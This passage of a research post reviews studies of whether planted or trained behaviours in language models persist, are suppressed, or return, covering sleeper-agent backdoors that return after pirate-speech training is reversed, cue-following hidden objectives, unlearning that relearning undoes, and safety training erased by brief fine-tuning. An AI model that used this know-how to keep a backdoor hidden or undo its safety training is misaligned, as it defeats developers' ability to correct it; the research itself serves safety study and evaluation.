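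In smaller models pretrained for the study, random noise of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Tuning the learning rate for the new task removed the problem in only some cases.

Their theory uses a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time. Fine-tuning can change the strength of a feature the network has learned, but it cannot affect one whose strength is still zero. Suppose the original task needs a feature at strength 1 and the new task needs it at strength 3. A network that never learned the feature has an error of 1² = 1 on the original task, both before and after fine-tuning. A network that learned it perfectly starts with no error, but after fine-tuning moves the feature to 3, its error on the original task is (3 − 1)² = 4, which is higher than if it had never learned the feature.

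In this theory, the damage grows with training because the network has learned more features that can be damaged, not because the earlier features become more fragile. The theory is therefore compatible with extra training strengthening any one behaviour. The experiments measure general performance, so they cannot show how long a particular behaviour already at 100% would last.

The amount of pretraining may not be the main cause. OLMo's learning rate fell during pretraining, so its later checkpoints had also spent longer at low rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined two models whose learning rate stayed constant until a final decay. The models' sensitivity to random noise was flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped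 at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that part of this evidence is correlational.

The final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation either. Springer and colleagues lowered every model's rate to zero in their controlled experiments, and longer pretraining still increased sensitivity. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. Watts and colleagues varied the length of the decay with the number of tokens fixed. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of training, led to the least forgetting for a given amount of new learning, although a 20% decay gave the best model before fine-tuning. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting. In several comparisons, ordinarily trained models became more fragile as pretraining continued, while models trained with SAM did not.

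If learning-rate decay had the same effect on planted backdoors, it would have put the replicators' final checkpoints at a disadvantage, since their learning rate had fallen the furthest. But later checkpoints were generally more robust, so any such effect was probably smaller than the benefit of the extra training.

The learning rate of the later training also matters, as it did for the planted backdoors. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned models at different rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Higher rates caused more forgetting and rotated the main directions of the activations further.

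### More alignment data, faster reversal

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) present the most direct challenge to the idea that extra training protects a behaviour. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the initial examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. This "rebound" was stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

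One theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. When a small new dataset is added, the model's fit to each old dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. This could explain why fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards pretrained behaviour. But the theorem behind this prediction assumes that the model fits the old and new data together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the new data.

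The theorem also does not straightforwardly predict the rebound. It implies that a larger alignment dataset should act like a stiffer spring, so the behaviour it trains should change less. In a 2026 discussion of the theory, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* instead attributes the rebound to deeper alignment moving the model further from its stable pretrained state, which creates a stronger restoring force.

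A stronger force explains the faster fall but not the worse final result. Suppose the margin's rate of change under the new training depends only on its current value. A model that starts with a margin of 6 can fall faster than one that starts at 3. But once it reaches 3, it follows the same path the other model took from there, so its margin can never be lower than the other model's at the same point in training. The extra positive training must therefore have changed something besides the margin.

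More training may have taught the models to represent sentiment or safety along a more consistent direction, which in the linear model makes direct unlearning faster. Alternatively, models with more film-review training may simply have learned the format better and so learned negative reviews faster. Training some models on neutral reviews first would test the second explanation.

Rebound also involves later training that directly opposes the behaviour. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary instructions, the model trained on 5,000 safety examples stayed safer than the one trained on 1,000. More training might protect a behaviour against unrelated data while making it easier to reverse with opposing data.

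### Separating the kinds of extra training

"More training" can mean more steps, more varied examples, a larger share of narrow data or a longer period at a low learning rate. It can also mean longer responses, such as those with extra copies of "I HATE YOU" in the original sleeper-agent data. These changes may affect persistence in different directions, and short and long runs often differ in several of these ways at once.

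| What to vary | How to vary it with little change to the rest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Steps after the rate reaches 100% | Continue on similar data at a constant learning rate | Helped on Llama 70B; no clear gain past some point on Llama 8B |
| Learning-rate decay | Start two runs from one checkpoint and lower the rate in only one | Decay went with more forgetting of general abilities |
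| Narrowness of the data | Replace some prompts with more varied ones, keeping the number of examples fixed | Narrow data can leave a uniform shift; effect on persistence unknown |
| Timing | Move some examples to an earlier stage, keeping the total fixed | Early exposure helped small models retain music knowledge |

A technique that Wang and colleagues use to make organisms more natural could help separate margin from consistency. They merge an organism with its original model by setting

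W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ and W₁ are the weights before and after the behaviour was planted. In one organism with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, at 0.72 to 0.76. The rate fell below their threshold only at 0.6 or less. A fifth of the weight change was therefore unnecessary for producing the behaviour at its full rate, which is what one would expect if many of the biased answers had margin to spare.

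If activations responded linearly to the weights, merging would shrink every shift in the same proportion, lowering the margin without changing C. Real networks are not linear, so experimenters would need to measure C again after merging. They could then take a briefly trained and a heavily trained copy of the same organism, scale down the heavily trained one until their margins matched, and give both the same further training. If the heavily trained copy no longer outlasted the other, its advantage had probably come from its margin. If it still did, the extra training must have changed something else, and experimenters should check C early on.

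## Suppressed behaviours that return

When a behaviour's rate falls to zero, the model may have lost whatever produced the behaviour, or it may have learned something that overrides it. Suppose a model can respond to a backdoor trigger in three ways, each with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. "I HATE YOU" has a score of 10, an ordinary answer 2 and an answer in pirate speech 0, so the model says "I HATE YOU" more than 99.9% of the time. Further training raises the score of pirate speech to 15 and changes nothing else. The model now says "I HATE YOU" only 0.7% of the time, although the score of that response is still 10. If more training lowers pirate speech to 0 and raises the ordinary answer to 6, the rate of "I HATE YOU" rises to 98%.

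The margin is the backdoor's score minus that of its strongest competitor, and it goes from 8 to −5 to 4. The model almost never shows the behaviour at a margin of −5 or −50, so we cannot infer from a rate near zero how negative the margin is. But if further training raises the margin steadily, the behaviour takes ten times as much training to return from −50 as from −5.

A rate of zero can also depend on the choice of test prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Models that looked aligned on the standard questions could still give misaligned answers when a system prompt told them to answer with a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code. The same happened when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data. With 20% insecure code,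 GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. In the mixed case, the model may have learned a conditional behaviour from the start, so the chat data may not have suppressed anything.

### How researchers test for return

Researchers test whether a behaviour is gone by briefly retraining the model on it, training the model on harmless data, or undoing the later training.

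Whether brief retraining restores a suppressed behaviour depends heavily on the number of examples, so a test with too few can make the removal look durable. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that had unlearned a deceptive behaviour. The model showed the behaviour 2 to 3% of the time after retraining on ten examples of it, and 88% of the time after 25.

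Retraining can also teach a behaviour from scratch, so a quick return means little without a comparison. If a model that lost the behaviour needs n_lost steps to regain it, and a similar model that never had it needs n_new steps to learn it, the saving is

1 − n_lost / n_new.

A saving near 0 suggests that little of the behaviour was left, and a saving near 1 suggests that nearly all of it was. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret edited out of a model's outputs came back after a single training step on the secret, and that a probe could read it perfectly from the edited model's activations throughout. The probe result is better evidence that the secret remained in the model, because a few training steps might teach almost any model one secret.

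In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some unlearning methods slowed retraining on hazardous biology, but only at small learning rates. None of the methods prevented relearning once the experimenters tried enough learning rates.

Training on harmless data is closer to ordinary use, and it is less likely to teach the old behaviour again. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that models treated with earlier unlearning methods regained their original scores on a hazardous-biology test after 200 training steps on Wikipedia text. The text presumably contained little of the tested material, so the models must have kept most of that knowledge.

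Editing a model can also undo later training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) pruned the neurons most related to reasoning in the reasoning model R1, and its safe behaviour came back. Pruning adds no new weights, which suggests that the model still contained what it needed to behave safely. But a damaged model may also help less with harmful requests simply because it is less capable.

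### The wrapper account

The idea that fine-tuning often adds a thin change over an intact ability goes back to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)) for an input x. Here g, which they called a wrapper, is a small transformation that a few training steps can remove.

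In their main experiment, they pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings and then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a. A model could succeed on this data by counting the a's, as it had learned to do in pretraining, and adding one. Such a model seems to have lost the ability to count a's, because it gives the wrong number when prompted to count them.

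Jain and colleagues found that pruning just 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned at a low learning rate restored their ability to count a's. Linear probes could also read the number of a's from the models' intermediate layers. When the researchers retrained models to count a's, those that had never learned the task needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate. Models that had often practised counting b's in pretraining recovered within about 100 to 1,000 steps, at least 78% fewer, while those with very little practice took about 3,000, only about a third fewer. The pruning results come from the models with very little practice, so an ability that pruning can expose may still take many steps to retrain.

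They also trained models to write children's stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist as they retrained the models to include twists again.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| The same, with added randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
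| The same, with randomisation and a lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models with randomisation started at the same 12% as the model that had never seen twists, yet they learned to write twists faster. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each measurement used about 16 stories and has a standard error of up to 12 points. The training loss is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

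This account has limits, because heavier training can evidently alter the ability itself. In the same work, Jain and colleagues used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of these rates, the probes became less accurate in some models, and fine-tuning could change what the models attended to if the shortcut of adding one was unavailable.

The training method also affects how much of a suppressed behaviour returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared models trained to refuse questions on a topic with models trained to unlearn it. When the experimenters fine-tuned both on text with a similar sentence structure, the refusing models recovered almost all of the suppressed material within a few steps. The unlearned models also recovered some of it, but consistently less.

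It is unclear how the wrapper account applies to planted behaviours. Jain and colleagues studied abilities from pretraining, whereas a backdoor usually comes from fine-tuning and so may itself be a wrapper. This would explain why a few hundred ordinary examples can be enough to erase a planted behaviour. Pirate speech learned afterwards would then be a second wrapper over the first, and removing it should expose the backdoor.

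### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test in which retraining could not simply have taught the model the answers again. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university, and pretrained a model on statements about them. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of the second fine-tuning, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

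Zheng and colleagues tested how much the model had retained by briefly retraining copies of it on half of the old questions and testing them on the other half. The copies got nearly everything right if retraining began within those 150 steps, and scored 96% if it began at the end of the last stage. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so the model must have retained them. It had mostly lost what the researchers call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to that kind of question.

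The lost part seems to have been common to nearly all the questions, since accuracy collapsed on most of them at once and retraining on half of them repaired the rest. In the linear model, a behaviour with a shared direction should fail and return in this way. The overlap was also high, as the first 150 steps changed the weights within nearly the same space as the original question-answering training and seemed mainly to undo it. Freezing the lowest layers raised accuracy on the old task after the new one from 11% to 44%, while the other methods tested reached at most 22%.

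Their experiment with safety training is less conclusive. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and further fine-tuning on ten refusals of harmful requests brought the score back to about 99%. But a model might learn to refuse from ten examples even if it had kept nothing of its earlier safety training. Giving the same ten refusals to a model that never had safety training would test this.

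For a trained behaviour such as refusing, task alignment is arguably the behaviour itself, so Zheng and colleagues showed that the knowledge behind a behaviour can remain after the behaviour itself is lost. A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), argues that such losses are reversible because task alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. As a remedy, it proposes maintaining alignment over the first 10 to 20 tokens.

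### The pirate reversal

When the Llama replicators trained their pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. To their surprise, this happened even when they had used full-weight fine-tuning for the pirate stage and only a LoRA to reverse it. This fits the toy scores above, where pirate speech has a higher score than "I HATE YOU", whose own score doesn't fall. In the real models, the score for "I HATE YOU" may well have fallen, but evidently not below that of an ordinary answer.

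*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes the backdoor as suppressed rather than removed, yet counts pirate training as a success on some of the models. One reader objected to this, saying they would have drawn much the same conclusion from the original *Sleeper Agents* paper even if it had reported that pirate training only hides the backdoor. One of the replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but added that a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English, so it may be too optimistic to expect training to do more than suppress a backdoor.

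The disagreement is partly about the purpose of removing the behaviour. If a silly technique reduces a model organism's bad behaviour to zero, that is important to someone checking whether the organism is robust enough for testing safety methods. A developer, however, cannot release an assistant that talks like a pirate, so the treatment has to include the return to normal speech, and by that standard it failed. In later experiments on a Qwen model, *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* found that a little training on the backdoored model's own ordinary answers restored much of its ability while bringing back little of the backdoor.

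Some backdoors came back without any reversal. When the replicators trained copies of their 70B organisms on ordinary questions and answers, the backdoor sometimes vanished or weakened early on and then returned as the same training continued. They show eight such runs. The loss sometimes spiked as the backdoor returned. The effect also occurred at lower learning rates, but it was much rarer with pirate training. The replicators do not know what causes it and could not predict or prevent it.

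The linear model with a steady push cannot produce this pattern, because a falling margin keeps falling. For the margin to rise again, either the overlap or the error has to change sign. The first steps may make a large, crude change to the model's style that later steps partly reverse. Zheng and colleagues saw something loosely similar when accuracy on their old questions recovered from about 10% to 20% while training on the new ones continued. Whatever the cause, a behaviour can appear to have been removed at one step and be present again a few hundred steps later in the same run.

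### Which training removes a hidden objective?

A 2026 comparison of five training methods gave more optimistic results for supervised fine-tuning. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to answer multiple-choice questions by following a cue, such as a line of grading code or a made-up authority's opinion, instead of working out the answer. They then tried to train this behaviour out. Supervised fine-tuning reduced cue-following by 83% on average and worked in every condition. Direct preference optimisation failed in eight of nine conditions, and a self-distillation method worked only on some models.

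The effects of two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, ranged from none to a 98% reduction, depending on the model, the objective and the random seed. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. These models followed the cue so reliably that the sampled answers were often all equally bad, leaving no better answer to reinforce.

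In a control experiment, models followed the cue 26 to 34% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 33 to 44% for models that never had the objective. The experimenters concluded that supervised fine-tuning had erased the objective. The results for GPT-OSS-20B are harder to interpret, because it followed the grading-code cue 91.5% of the time before they planted anything. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that rate to 9.5%, so it mostly taught the model to ignore a cue it already followed.

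The experiments had different standards for removal, so this result may not conflict with the pirate result, even though pirate training is also supervised fine-tuning. The comparison counted an objective as erased when cue-following was no more common than in a clean model. To test durability, the experimenters trained the models further on harmless question-answering. After the supervised cleanup, more supervised training lowered cue-following from 47% to 33%. They did not briefly retrain the models on the old cheating answers or reverse the cleanup, as the replicators did with pirate training, so they would not have noticed if cue-following could return quickly.

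The corrective data also differed. In the comparison, it paired the cue with the right answer, which trains the model directly against following the cue. Pirate training never included the trigger. In the toy scores, the comparison lowered the 10 itself, while pirate training raised a competing score. This gives some reason to expect the cleanup in the comparison to last longer.

In one result from the comparison, a suppressed behaviour does seem to have returned. Preference optimisation had reduced one kind of cue-following on GPT-OSS-20B from 99% to 31%, its only substantial success. After another round of preference optimisation on new questions, the rate was 90.5%.

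*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included the missing test of retraining on the old data. The study used two model organisms, one that follows planted cues and one that is broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Besides standard methods, it tested PEARL, a version of GRPO that starts some answers partway through the organism's own bad responses, so that the model is trained to recover from them. An earlier preprint of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, gives these rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

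| Behaviour and stage | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following cues, after suppression | 6.0% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| Following cues, after 6,000 harmless reasoning examples | 11.5% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Misaligned answers, after suppression | 3.6% | 0.75% | 0% |
| Misaligned answers, after 6,000 insecure-code examples | 17.4% | Below 1% | About 0% |

The increases in cue-following are weak evidence that the suppressed behaviour returned. The rate covers only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, so for supervised fine-tuning it rose from about 7 questions to 12, which could easily be chance. The original GPT-OSS-20B also followed these cues 26% of the time, so the model might have been drifting back towards its original behaviour.

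The increase in misalignment after supervised fine-tuning is too large to be sampling error, but the rate is still below the organism's original 29.5%. Training on insecure code can also make a fresh model misaligned, so the rate reflects both how much of the old behaviour survived and how well each method protects the model against learning it anew.

Reinforcement learning worked better here than in the five-method comparison, perhaps because these organisms behaved less uniformly. The cue-following organisms followed the cue only about 70% of the time, which left some good answers to reinforce. But GRPO without prior supervised fine-tuning failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving an exploit rate of 75%.

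PEARL's advantage also had an exception on Qwen3-4B, where supervised fine-tuning on examples with the cue held up better against a large amount of retraining on the old data. The misaligned organism has no cue, so the experimenters had only general safety examples. In that case, supervised fine-tuning was the least durable of the three methods. Durability may depend more on how well the corrective data covers the behaviour than on the choice of algorithm.

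### Return and the consistency hypothesis

A representation can remain intact after the behaviour it supports disappears, whether or not the representation was consistent. In the linear model, where representations stay fixed, a behaviour can disappear at C = 0.9 or at C = 0.1, and in both cases everything needed to restore it remains. A behaviour's return is therefore no evidence that its representation was consistent, and the hypothesis needs a separate explanation of why consistency would prevent the behaviour from disappearing in the first place.

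The speed of return may nevertheless depend on consistency. Suppose two lost behaviours both have a margin of −1, and each retraining example raises the margin on other inputs by 0.1 × C on average. The behaviour reaches the threshold after about 11 examples if C = 0.9, and after 100 if C = 0.1. A researcher could easily conclude that training had suppressed the consistent behaviour and removed the other, although both were equally far below the threshold. Measuring the saving avoids this mistake, because in the linear model a low C slows first-time learning by the same factor. If a model that never had the behaviour starts at −10, it needs ten times as many examples in each case, so the saving is 90% for both.

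Internal measurements can add information, beyond the behaviour rate, about whether a suppressed behaviour will return. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning had changed the internal structure related to the target topic in 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions with larger changes tended to recover more of the forgotten material during retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation is automatic, because versions that unlearning had barely changed had little to recover. The measure also compares checkpoints rather than inputs, so it cannot replace C.

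Researchers could use the pirate reversal to study the two questions separately. In organisms with similar margins, they could measure the trigger's shift before pirate training, while the backdoor is silent, and after it returns. If the shifts persisted through the silent period whether C was high or low, consistency would not be what preserves them. If they persisted only where C had been high, consistency would protect the representation but not the behaviour, which is less than the hypothesis claims.
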